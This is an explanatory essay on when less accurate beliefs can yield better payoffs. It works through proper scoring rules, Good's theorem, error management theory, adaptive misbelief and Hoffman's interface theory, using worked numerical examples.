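# When a less accurate belief does better: instrumental rationality, epistemic accuracy and what reward selects for

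## Accurate beliefs, useful beliefs, and why the two usually go together

A person is epistemically rational to the extent that she forms beliefs that fit her evidence and so tend to be accurate. She is instrumentally rational to the extent that she chooses whatever best serves her goals. Philosophers, economists, biologists and machine-learning researchers all use some version of this distinction. Most of the time it makes no practical difference, because accurate beliefs help people get what they want. The interesting cases are the exceptions, in which someone with a less accurate belief reliably does better than someone with a more accurate one. To recognise a real exception, we need a fairly exact idea of the rule, which is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

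### Two verdicts on one belief

Bondy (2012), in *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, shows that the same belief can meet one of the epistemic and practical standards and fail the other, so we can't reserve epistemic standards for beliefs and practical ones for actions. He borrows a case from the philosopher John Heil. Alexei has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but he desperately wants their marriage to last. He knows that he will treat her coldly unless he believes she is faithful, and that the marriage is too fragile to survive it. So when she tells him that everything is all right, he believes her. His belief goes against his evidence, but it makes good practical sense ("practical" is Bondy's word for what this report calls "instrumental"). In Bondy's other example, Winston lives in a totalitarian society where people who call the society unfree get into serious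 trouble. He knows that if he believes it is unfree he will probably end up saying so, which gives him a practical reason not to believe it.

In both cases the accurate belief does harm only indirectly, through a tone of voice or a careless remark that the believer cannot suppress. With better self-control, Alexei could suspect the worst, behave warmly and keep his marriage. So we should ask of any supposedly useful falsehood whether the gain requires the false belief or only the different behaviour.

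A person can also be epistemically rational and still be wrong. If a skilled liar deceives a careful reasoner, the reasoner holds a false belief but has made no mistake in reasoning. Philosophers disagree about why evidence should have this authority over belief. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, defends the common view that a belief is justified when its holder formed it in a way that tends to lead to truth, while Bondy denies that epistemic rationality is a matter of pursuing a goal. Both would fault Alexei, so their disagreement does not matter here.

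### Credences and how to score them

Beliefs come in degrees. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) lays out the standard treatment, in which a credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition. If Ada is 65% sure that it will rain, her credence in rain is 0.65. Credences have to obey the laws of probability, so her credence in no rain must be 0.35.

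A common measure of a credence's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain but may announce any number she likes. If she announces 0.7, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and announces 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Hedging down to 0.5 also gives her 0.25. In general, a forecaster with credence *p* who announces *r* expects

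p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she announces exactly what she believes. A rule under which honesty gives the best expected score is called a proper scoring rule. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 from announcing that rain is certain, so she would do best by exaggerating as far as the scale allows.

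Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is only part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, while a forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones gets close to the perfect score of zero. The argument for honesty also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but a newspaper that forecasts a bank run may start one.

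### Good's theorem

A proper scoring rule favours accuracy by design, but why should ordinary payoffs (money, offspring, standing, reward) favour it too? In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a version of this question with a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The probability that Eclipse wins can be calculated given only that the champion jockey will ride him, or given that fact and much other evidence. Everyone would prefer to bet on the second figure. Ayer doubted that the view he was attacking, on which each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, could explain this preference.

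The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note of 1967, which proved that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected payoff and often raises it. L. J. Savage had already proved the result independently in 1954, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, also left a proof, published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

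For the proof, suppose an agent must pick one act from a list and can first make a free observation with possible results 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an act *a* and a result *k*, let f(a, k) be the sum, over all possible states of the world, of her credence that the state holds *and* the result is *k*, multiplied by the payoff of *a* in that state. This is the part of *a*'s expected payoff that comes from the cases where the observation gives *k*.

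If she does not look, she must use the same act whatever the result would have been. Her best expected payoff is the largest value, over all acts *a*, of

f(a, 1) + f(a, 2) + f(a, 3) + …

If she looks, she can pick a separate best act for each result, and she expects

[largest f(a, 1)] + [largest f(a, 2)] + [largest f(a, 3)] + …

Under each result, the act she would have chosen without looking contributes at most as much as the best act available under that result. Summed over all the results, the total for looking first is therefore at least as big as the total for choosing without looking, which is the theorem. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can give each state in a federation the tax regime best suited to it. Its citizens' total income cannot be lower than it would be under a government that must impose a single regime everywhere.

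Suppose two states, A and B, are equally likely, and there are two acts, "bet on A" and "bet on B". The right bet pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. A free test identifies the true state 80% of the time.

| | Test indicates A | Test indicates B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bet on B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Someone who ignores the test has an expected value of 0.5 from either row, while someone who uses it can take the larger entry in each column and expect 0.8. Using the test also makes her credences more accurate in expectation, lowering her expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. Pettigrew credits the general result behind that improvement to the philosopher Graham Oddie, who proved in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's credences. Ahmed and Salow stress that these results hold only in expectation. The test is wrong one time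 in five, and someone who ignored it and guessed correctly then does better than someone who trusted it.

The gain disappears when the same act is best whatever the test indicates. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of A. A result indicating B only lowers her credence in A to about 0.69, so she bets on A either way and the test earns her nothing. She still expects to become more accurate, because her expected Brier score falls from 0.09 to about 0.075.

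This gap between accuracy and payoff arises because Pettigrew, crediting Hosiasson, defines the practical value of a set of credences as the payoff of the act they lead their holder to choose. In the even-odds case, if the test has indicated A, the right credence is 0.8. A person who inflates it to 0.99 makes the same bet and does just as well, but one who deflates it to 0.4 switches to B, which has an expected payoff of 0.2 by the correct odds. Judged by those odds, a distorted credence can match the expected payoff of the correct one but never exceed it, because the correct one already leads to the best act.

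Inflated credences are often harmless in a given decision, but nobody holds a belief for the sake of one decision. If the person at 0.99 is offered a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if A is true, she will buy it and lose ten cents on average. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) bases a theory of epistemic norms on this kind of point. Accurate beliefs help with nearly everything a person might try to do, most of which she can't foresee. Willoughby adds that someone in the habit of flouting the evidence may be unable to stop when the stakes rise, and that other people have little reason to trust her judgment. He compares accuracy to health, which is worth having whatever one's particular goals are. He also concedes that people can ignore the evidence about politics, religion and public scandals "with seemingly little repercussion", whereas denying that there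 are cars on the road would change someone's life very quickly.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's proof is valid, so if a false belief helps on average, either one of the proof's premises doesn't hold in that case or people have misidentified the benefit. The proof relies mainly on five assumptions.

1. The agent acts optimally on its beliefs. In the proof she revises her credences correctly and then takes the best act by their light. A person who gives up too easily may do better with an inflated view of her chances, because one error offsets the other. The same goes for a computer program that plans badly from a good model.

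2. Thinking and information are free. In practice attention, memory and time all cost something, and a crude picture can beat a detailed one once the bill comes in. Among Bayesians, as Wheeler reports, the received view is that purported exceptions to Good's principle are no exceptions at all and involve some hidden cost of learning.

3. The belief affects the world only through the chosen act. A 2021 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a homely example. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography can look up the villain for free before choosing, and is wise not to, since knowing would spoil the book. Confidence that itself speeds a recovery breaks the same assumption from the pleasant side.

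4. Other people do not respond to the belief. Winston's trouble starts here. Schwarz has a cleaner case: a psychologist works out which of two boxes a person would pick with no evidence either way, and puts a dollar in that one. A friend who has seen the boxes then offers a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. The person who ignores the note gets the dollar for certain, and the person who follows it expects 90 cents.

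5. The score measures what it claims to measure. Payoff in the theorem is whatever the agent actually receives. If a forecasting prize goes only to first place, or an examiner gives marks for answers that sound right, better information still raises the expected payoff. It does so partly by showing the agent how to win the prize or please the examiner, and the accuracy of what the agent tells people can fall.

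Ahmed and Salow challenge a further premise, that an observer can tell exactly what she has learned. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance places the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so "even" seems twice as likely as "odd", although the true position is odd. At an even position the mistake is reversed. Suppose the observer is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she declines both, but if she looks, she always buys the losing bet. An obvious objection is that an observer who knew her evidence was "52 to 54" could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that she does not know precisely what her evidence is. They acknowledge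 that this account of perception is contested, and if she instead puts most of her credence on the middle position, which is also a natural assumption, looking is a good idea. The example is a reason to call the theorem substantive, but it gives little reason to avoid gathering evidence.

### Luck, caution and misbelief proper

Many supposed examples of useful false belief turn out to be something else. The psychologist McKay and the philosopher Dennett sort them most carefully in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), which asks whether natural selection could ever favour a false belief as such. They define a misbelief as a belief that departs to some degree from the facts. Here we also count overconfident credences. They accept a misbelief as an adaptation only if it is systematically beneficial, the benefit can't be explained by cautious action alone, and the benefit comes from the misbelief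 itself, not just from the system that produced it.

The benefit of a false belief must be systematic, which rules out cases of luck. McKay and Dennett take an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich in which Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. This one crash isn't evidence against the value of knowing departure times, because selection acts on what happens reliably and Good's theorem concerns expectations.

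Caution is easy to mistake for false belief. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost certain that it is empty. To do so they need only believe, correctly, that a car *might* be coming, though an observer might think they believe that one is coming. McKay and Dennett, drawing on Michael Bratman, suggest imagining that the pedestrian has to bet her life on whether there is a car. She would bet that there isn't. An animal may likewise refuse a doubtful food without having any opinion about whether the food is poisonous. When the only evidence for a false belief is behaviour that favours avoiding one kind of error, caution can also explain that behaviour, and it is usually the simpler explanation.

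A system that makes errors can be useful even if the errors themselves are not. A smoke detector that goes off too readily is better than one that misses fires, but its false alarms help no one, and a detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still. To describe a device whose error is itself useful, McKay and Dennett had to invent an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to get its owner out of bed. But the owner will catch on and subtract ten minutes. Brains make similar corrections when people wear inverting or distorting lenses. The wearers blunder about at first, but within days they act almost normally because they have learned to discount what they see. A useful falsehood lasts only where whatever uses it cannot check it or has no memory of where it came from.

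McKay and Dennett review several candidates for adaptive misbelief, including religious belief, self-deception and delusion. They think only positive illusions (flattering beliefs about oneself, one's prospects and one's family) meet all the requirements. They still think accurate beliefs are usually the useful ones. Natural selection may reward only survival, they write, but "the exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances."

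Even in the surviving cases, they do not claim that a belief helps because it is false. A mother who thinks her child is cleverer than average may look after the child more devotedly, whether or not she is right. On this account, selection could favour a disposition to hold certain beliefs whatever the evidence, and some people with that disposition will be right.

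## False alarms: when one kind of mistake costs more than the other

An animal that hears a rustle in the grass can mistakenly run when nothing is there, which wastes a little energy, or stay when there is a predator, which may kill it. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000 that natural selection has adapted minds to such imbalances, and called the idea error management theory. Haselton and Nettle (2006) developed it into a general account of human bias in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argue that where one kind of error regularly did our ancestors much more harm than the other, selection favoured systems that tend to make the less harmful error, even if those systems make more errors in total.

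McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate the same principle with a winnower, a farm machine that blows chaff away from grain. A stronger blast removes more chaff but also carries off some of the wheat. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the farmer should set the blower below the speed that would give the fewest errors.

### How small a chance is worth acting on

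Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right action would have earned. An animal with credence *p* that a predator is present expects to lose (1 − p)F by running and pM by staying. It should run when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

The animal should run when the probability of a predator is above its decision threshold. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose the animal correctly estimates a 2% chance of a predator. Its expected loss is 0.98 if it runs and 1.98 if it stays, so it should run. On average, there will be no predator in 98 of every 100 such cases, even though the animal's estimate is correct each time.

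The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and McKay and Efferson stress that it falls fastest as this ratio first rises above one. It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 33% when a miss is twice as bad, and 17% when a miss is five times as bad. Raising the ratio from five to twenty lowers it only to 5%. Even a modest imbalance can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

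Haselton and Nettle derive their threshold differently, using signal detection theory, which deals with picking out a signal from noise. They ask how strong the evidence must be before an animal should treat a shape as a snake. Their measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the shape if it is a snake divided by the probability of seeing it if it is a stick. In their example there are nine sticks for every snake. If a missed snake does 50 times as much harm as a needless retreat, the animal should retreat whenever the ratio is above about 0.18. Just above that threshold, the animal is still more than five times as likely to see such a shape when the object is a stick as when it is a snake.

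An animal with perfectly accurate credences would also retreat at a ratio of 0.18, even though that threshold looks like a strong bias towards seeing snakes. Combining the ratio with the nine-to-one odds against a snake gives a credence of about 2%, which matches the retreat threshold of 1/(1 + 50). Haselton and Nettle count a threshold as unbiased only when the likelihood ratio is 1, and McKay and Efferson reply that this is right only if the two states are equally common. If the odds against a snake were still nine to one but both errors were equally harmful, an accurate animal should retreat only once the ratio reached 9, which Haselton and Nettle would call a bias *against* snakes.

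### Biased action and biased belief

Nothing in the derivation requires a false belief, and this is the main objection from critics of error management theory. McKay and Dennett's warning about caution, in the case of the pedestrian who looks before crossing an empty road, applies here too. McKay and Efferson distinguish biased behaviour from biased cognition, and only the second involves misbelief. Someone's behaviour is biased if she makes one kind of error more often than the other. Her cognition is biased if her beliefs depart systematically from those that a Bayesian, who revises credences by the rules of probability, would hold on the same evidence.

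Haselton and Nettle blur belief and behaviour when they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On that definition, an animal that runs when it puts the chance of a predator at 2% has adopted the belief that a predator is there, although it thinks there almost certainly isn't one. McKay and Efferson imagine George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he needs only a 1% chance of success to make an approach worthwhile, and he knows that 2% of women would welcome one. He will approach every woman he meets and almost always be turned down, even though he judges his chances correctly. If error management theory is only the claim that selection favours the less harmful kind of error, it is correct, but it follows directly from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) continue the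 looser usage in *The evolution of error*, where they claim that biases in behaviour or cognition can improve decisions. This is plainly true of behaviour but much harder to show for cognition.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which kind of bias produced it. A man who approaches too many women may overestimate the chance that each is interested, how much he loses by missing an opportunity, or how often he is in a setting where rejection does him little harm. McKay and Efferson show that each of these errors raises the rate of approaches, as do many combinations of them.

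Two of the theory's best-known examples are stronger evidence than this, because the researchers collected judgments as well as actions. In the first, Neuhoff and his colleagues played sounds through loudspeakers moving on cables. Listeners judged that sounds of rising loudness, which usually means an approaching source, were moving faster than matched sounds of falling loudness. They also judged them to be closer when the distance was the same. Neuhoff's explanation is that it is better to be ready too early than too late. The listeners were reporting what they heard and had nothing to avoid, so cautious action does not easily explain the result.

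The second example is men's perception of sexual interest. Haselton and Nettle argue that a missed sexual opportunity reduced ancestral men's number of offspring more than a rejection did, so selection should have led men to overestimate women's interest. In an experiment Abbey published in 1982, men and women who didn't know each other interacted briefly in pairs while hidden observers of both sexes rated them. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Since both groups watched the same events, McKay and Efferson accept that this suggests a real cognitive bias in at least one group, but the comparison doesn't show which group was wrong. They add that men and women might have different expectations because they were brought up differently, and that past experience might justify both sets of expectations. However, they think Haselton and Buss have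 good evidence against a related suggestion.

Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases of perception like the one for approaching sounds, but argues that biases in considered belief are learned. One example is women's tendency to doubt that men intend to commit to them, which Haselton and Buss trace to the harm ancestral women suffered if they were deserted with a child. Fox cites studies in which the tendency was absent among women past menopause and among women strongly interested in a committed relationship. This fits well with the idea that people learn to adjust their beliefs to the harm each mistake would do them, but an inherited rule that responds to circumstances could also produce it.

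A decisive test has to make accurate and inaccurate believers act differently. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett in which people foraged on a computer, guessing whether each next try would find food. The sequence was as random as coin tosses, yet people guessed as if finds came in streaks. Both errors cost the same, but the guesses still don't settle what people believed. Every guessing strategy does equally well against a fair coin, so people who knew that the sequence was random could also have guessed streaks. McKay and Efferson propose telling participants that there will be exactly 50 finds and 50 failures. If the first two tries are finds, the chance of a third is 48/98, so an accurate believer will guess failure and anyone who still bets on the streak will lose money on average.

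### An experiment with uneven stakes

In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to separate the effect of present costs from that of an evolved bias. They recruited 670 people at the University of Zurich. In each round, one person secretly rolled a die. The state was "red" on a 1 or 2 and "blue" otherwise, so blue was twice as likely. The others, usually 34 people, took turns guessing the state, each after receiving a private signal that was right 60% of the time.

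The researchers varied three things, which gave eight treatments.

- **Stakes.** With even stakes, a right guess won 3 francs and a wrong one lost 3. With uneven stakes, the amounts doubled to 6 when the state was red, so an error cost 12 francs under red and 6 under blue.
- **Wording.** Some people read neutral descriptions of their gains and losses. Others read, for the red state only, that the experimenters would "reward" or "punish" them. Efferson and colleagues hoped that this would activate a suspected bias towards seeing hidden agents behind events, which might have evolved because overlooking a hostile person was so dangerous.
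- **Company.** Some people could see earlier guesses and others could not.

An accurate player who sees only her own signal has a credence in red of 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. With even stakes, the formula puts her threshold for guessing red at 50%, so she should always guess blue. With uneven stakes, the threshold is 6/(6 + 12), or 33%, so she should guess the color of her signal, which will be red about 47% of the time.

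In the experiment, uneven stakes raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. The change of wording had no detectable effect. Seeing other people's guesses did not reliably change the average, but when the stakes were uneven, it made guesses within a group more alike, and some groups settled on the wrong answer.

The shift of about 42 percentage points is close to what the formula predicts for people with accurate beliefs. Both observed rates are somewhat higher than predicted. Since participants didn't report how likely they thought red was, noisy choice, attitudes to risk and overestimating the probability of red could all have contributed. The wording result is weaker evidence, because a few words about reward and punishment on a screen may be too mild to trigger a fear of hidden enemies, if people have one.

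Efferson and colleagues also modelled how a true cognitive bias affects someone who keeps learning. Suppose a woman looks repeatedly at a stick and sometimes sees a snake, without knowing she is prone to this. Her credence in a snake rises on average only if she sees snakes more often than she expects to. Say she thinks her eyes are right 90% of the time, and the bias doubles her false sightings from 10% to 20%. If she starts at even odds, she expects half of her looks to suggest a snake, but only a fifth do, so she grows less afraid. She never becomes sure it is a stick, though, because her fear tends to rise again once her credence falls below 1/8. If she instead thinks her eyes are right only 60% of the time, and the bias raises her false sightings from 40% to 60%, she grows more afraid on average, whatever her starting credence. A biased learner can therefore still get roughly the right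 answer, unless the bias is strong compared with how informative the learner thinks the evidence is.

### When the threshold cannot move

People in Zurich adjusted their thresholds to stakes they had only just read about. If some creatures can't do this, there is a good reply to critics of error management theory. Suppose an animal is built to run whenever its credence in a predator passes 50%, whatever the stakes. It loses 1 if it runs needlessly and 99 if it stays when there is a predator. When the true chance of a predator is 2%, the animal stays and loses 1.98 on average, whereas running would lose it 0.98. Selection could reduce this loss by inflating the animal's credence, even if it couldn't lower the threshold.

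The inflation has to raise a correct probability of 1% to 50%. Multiplying the odds of a predator by 99 does this, and it raises a correct 2% to 67%.

| Animal facing a 2% chance of a predator | Credence | Threshold | What it does | Average cost | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, adjustable threshold | 2% | 1% | Runs | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Accurate, fixed threshold | 2% | 50% | Stays | 1.98 | 0.02 |
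| Inflated, fixed threshold | 67% | 50% | Runs | 0.98 | 0.44 |

When the true chance is 0.5%, the inflated animal believes 33% and is again right to stay. At every level of danger it does what the accurate animal with the adjustable threshold does. It is much less accurate than the animal in the middle row but reliably outlives it, so here a false belief helps it survive. The false belief helps because it corrects for the fixed threshold, which keeps the animal from acting optimally on its beliefs, as the first assumption behind Good's theorem requires. The inflated animal never does better than one with an accurate belief and a threshold that suits how bad each mistake is.

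McKay and Efferson consider a different constraint, on the beliefs themselves. The best response to an approaching object is to estimate its arrival time correctly and then leave a safety margin. But if something prevents an unbiased estimate, one that is too early on average is better than one that is too late. They point out that the theory needs a constraint of this kind and that Haselton and Nettle never mention one. The constraint might be that accurate inference needs too much brain tissue, or that a general-purpose mind has to sacrifice accuracy in one domain for performance in another. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the common view among evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of many specialised modules, which selection could presumably adjust one at a time.

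Fixed links between belief and action are most plausible in simple creatures. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, model organisms that have no desires separate from their beliefs, so a belief alone triggers a response. If all the organisms judge the same proposition, and a true belief about it always benefits an organism more than a false one, the organism that makes the fewest errors is the fittest.

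The result changes when organisms judge different propositions. One of Roche and Sober's frogs judges only whether something is "a fly or a pellet". It is never wrong, but it eats every fly and pellet it sees. Another frog tries to tell flies from pellets and often fails. If pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good, the second frog does better even if it misidentifies each 99% of the time, because it occasionally refuses a pellet. It benefits from drawing the distinction, not from its mistakes, and a frog that drew the same distinction without mistakes would do better still.

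### One belief, many decisions

An inflated belief can also do damage in decisions other than the one it evolved for. Suppose our animal uses the same 67% credence to decide whether to abandon its nest, and that leaving needlessly and staying wrongly each bring a loss of 20. It should now leave only if the chance of danger is above 50%. At a true chance of 2% it should stay, for an average loss of 0.40, but its inflated belief makes it leave, for an average loss of 19.60. One such decision cancels the gain from 19 well-judged flights.

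Christopher Stephens's *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001) examines this kind of case. A standard example comes from Christopher Peacocke, who imagined a prey animal that registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives more often as a result. A commenter on Leiter's blog post *Evolution does not select for veridical perception* recalls Stephens concluding that the exaggeration helps if it belongs to a special-purpose response to predators, something like a startle. On this account, it helps much less if the animal has one general sense of distance, because food would then look closer too, and the animal would underestimate the effort of reaching it.

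Nanay treats "better safe than sorry" as the standard objection to the view that selection favours correct representation, but he defends a limited version of that view. He holds that correctness is an advantage in representations that directly cause and guide an action. An animal jumping a stream, for instance, gains nothing from seeing the far bank as nearer than it is.

Stephens's distinction creates a dilemma for error management theory. If an animal uses an exaggerated distance for many purposes, the exaggeration is clearly false, but it is also likely to be harmful. If the exaggerated signal only makes the animal run, it does little harm, but it is hard to say why the signal should mean "20 feet away", which is false, rather than "close enough to run from", which is true.

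## Perception shaped by payoff rather than by truth

An animal could do without perceiving distance if it had one sensation for "run" and another for "stay". The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks all perception works roughly like this. According to his interface theory, natural selection has shaped our senses to guide useful action, and the world as we perceive it may not resemble the real one at all. He compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different places on the hard drive, and showing their real locations would only get in the user's way. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which Hoffman co-wrote, describes space-time as our desktop and physical objects as its icons.

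This is a much bolder claim than error management theory makes. Under that theory, an animal may see a predator as closer than it really is, but the animal is still right that distance exists.

### A frog with three percepts

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, are critics of the theory, but they explain its logic well. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose that salinity comes in eleven equally common levels, and that the payoffs for laying eggs, from the freshest level to the saltiest, are

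0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0.

Berke and colleagues use these numbers as a sample payoff function. Suppose the frog has only three percepts, which we can call colours, so it has to see several salinity levels as the same colour. Whenever it breeds, it finds two pools of random salinity and chooses the one whose colour has the better average payoff. If the two colours are equally good, it picks at random.

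One frog groups pools by salinity into fresh (levels 1 to 4), middling (5 to 7) and salty (8 to 11). Another groups them by payoff into good (5 to 7), fair (3, 4, 8 and 9) and poor (1, 2, 10 and 11). Both frogs can recognise the best pools, but 53% of the time neither of the two pools on offer is one of them. The salinity frog must then guess, because fresh and salty pools are equally bad on average, and its expected payoff is 6.75. The payoff frog can still choose a fair pool over a poor one, so its expected payoff is 9.6. Over all pairs of pools, the salinity frog averages 12.7 and the payoff frog 14.2. The best division of the salinity scale into three ranges would raise the salinity frog's average only to 13.7.

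The payoff frog sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, so its colours do not follow the order of salinity. Interface theorists call perception veridical only if it preserves the world's structure, including order from less to more, and by this standard the payoff frog's perception is not veridical.

Payoffs that peak in the middle are common, because too much or too little of many things, including oxygen and blood glucose, harms the body. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, the interface theorists count every possible payoff function that reaches the maximum payoff somewhere. With eleven levels and eleven possible payoffs, only about two such functions in a million never change direction along the scale, and the share approaches zero as both numbers grow.

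This count treats all functions as equally likely, including those that jump wildly between neighbouring levels. The interface theorists reply that anyone who prefers a different weighting must explain why natural selection dictates it, and they doubt that anyone can. Berke and colleagues answer that there would be no point in perceiving an amount if similar amounts didn't usually have similar payoffs. This seems right, and it makes the two-in-a-million figure fairly meaningless. But it doesn't rule out cases like the salinity frog, where the payoffs for its eggs change smoothly and still peak in the middle.

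### What the theorem proves

Unlike the two frogs, which perceive different things, the competitors in the "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem have the same percepts but use them differently. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues assume that an organism knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what payoff each state brings, so it can calculate the correct credence in every state from any percept. An organism with the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state behind each percept and chooses the percept for which that state has the highest payoff. One with the "Fitness-only" strategy weights the payoff of every state by its credence and chooses the percept with the highest expected payoff.

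In their example, an organism must choose between two items of food that produce different percepts. Each could be any of three foods.

| | Payoff | Credence given percept 1 | Credence given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Food B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Food C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Expected payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

The Truth organism takes the first item to be food B, which has a payoff of 4, and the second to be food C, which has a payoff of 3. It therefore chooses the first item, whose expected payoff is 5. The Fitness-only organism chooses the second item, whose expected payoff is 6.6 because there is a one-in-five chance that it is food A, which has a high payoff.

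Fitness-only always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, so it can never do worse than Truth on that measure. Prakash and colleagues put the two strategies into an evolutionary game in which pairs of organisms take turns to claim territories. In a very large population, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction if the two strategies favour different territories. They calculate that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the chance of extinction is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. That is 33% with four percepts, 80% with eleven and 98% with 101. These figures measure how often Fitness-only wins, and its advantage in payoff could still be tiny.

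The manuscript derives this formula incorrectly. Prakash and colleagues count n ways for the two strategies to favour the same territory and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of territories, which gives 2/(n − 1). With two percepts, this gives an impossible probability of 2. The pairs they divide by consist of two different territories, so they exclude the cases in which both strategies favour the same one. The chance of agreement would be 1/n if all combinations of favourites were equally likely, but they aren't, because both strategies start from the same credences, and a percept whose most probable state is excellent will tend to have a high expected payoff too. The abstract of the version published in 2021 still states that the dominance of Fitness-only increases with the number of percepts. More percepts give the strategies more opportunities to disagree, but the manuscript's formula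 doesn't establish how often they will.

A more serious problem for the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem is that its losing strategy is an odd way to represent truth. Both organisms have the same accurate credences, and the Truth organism loses because it ignores most of them, like an animal that ignores a 2% chance of a predator because there probably isn't one. The Fitness-only organism acts optimally on correct credences, as the agent in Good's theorem does. So the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem gives no example of a false belief that beats an accurate one.

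Prakash and colleagues made this choice because vision scientists often model perception as a search for the scene most likely to have caused an image. Their theorem is a good argument against the claim that evolution favours acting on this single best guess. They say they gave both strategies credences about the objective world only to compare them on equal terms, and that in their own view perception makes no inferences about such a world. But the organism that wins in their theorem does make these inferences, so its success is poor evidence for their view.

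### A second use for the same percepts

Now suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. The payoff from feeding falls steadily from 20 at the freshest level to 0 at the saltiest. The frog keeps the same three colours but can learn the average feeding payoff of each.

| How the frog groups pools | Laying eggs | Finding larvae | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By payoff to the eggs | 14.2 | 10.0 | 24.2 |
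| By salinity | 12.7 | 13.2 | 25.9 |

Each of the payoff frog's colours covers a balanced mixture of fresh and salty pools, with an average feeding payoff of exactly 10, so when the frog is hungry it does no better than chance. The salinity frog can go to the fresh pools, and if the two tasks come up equally often, it gains more from feeding than it loses from breeding.

In 2012, Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh considered whether serving more goals should make perception veridical. They wrote that "there is no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. In 2019, the philosopher Manolo Martínez published "Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth", which he called a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's theory. Berke and colleagues know of only one earlier paper that took multiple goals into account.

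An interface theorist could reply that the colours the frog sees might change when it gets hungry, so that it has one interface for breeding and another for feeding. Berke and colleagues answer that human perception doesn't seem to work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some psychologists disagree, citing experiments in which hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. In later work, the effect vanished when the experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the dispute is not settled and argue only that if our goals cannot alter what we see, one perceptual system has to serve them all.

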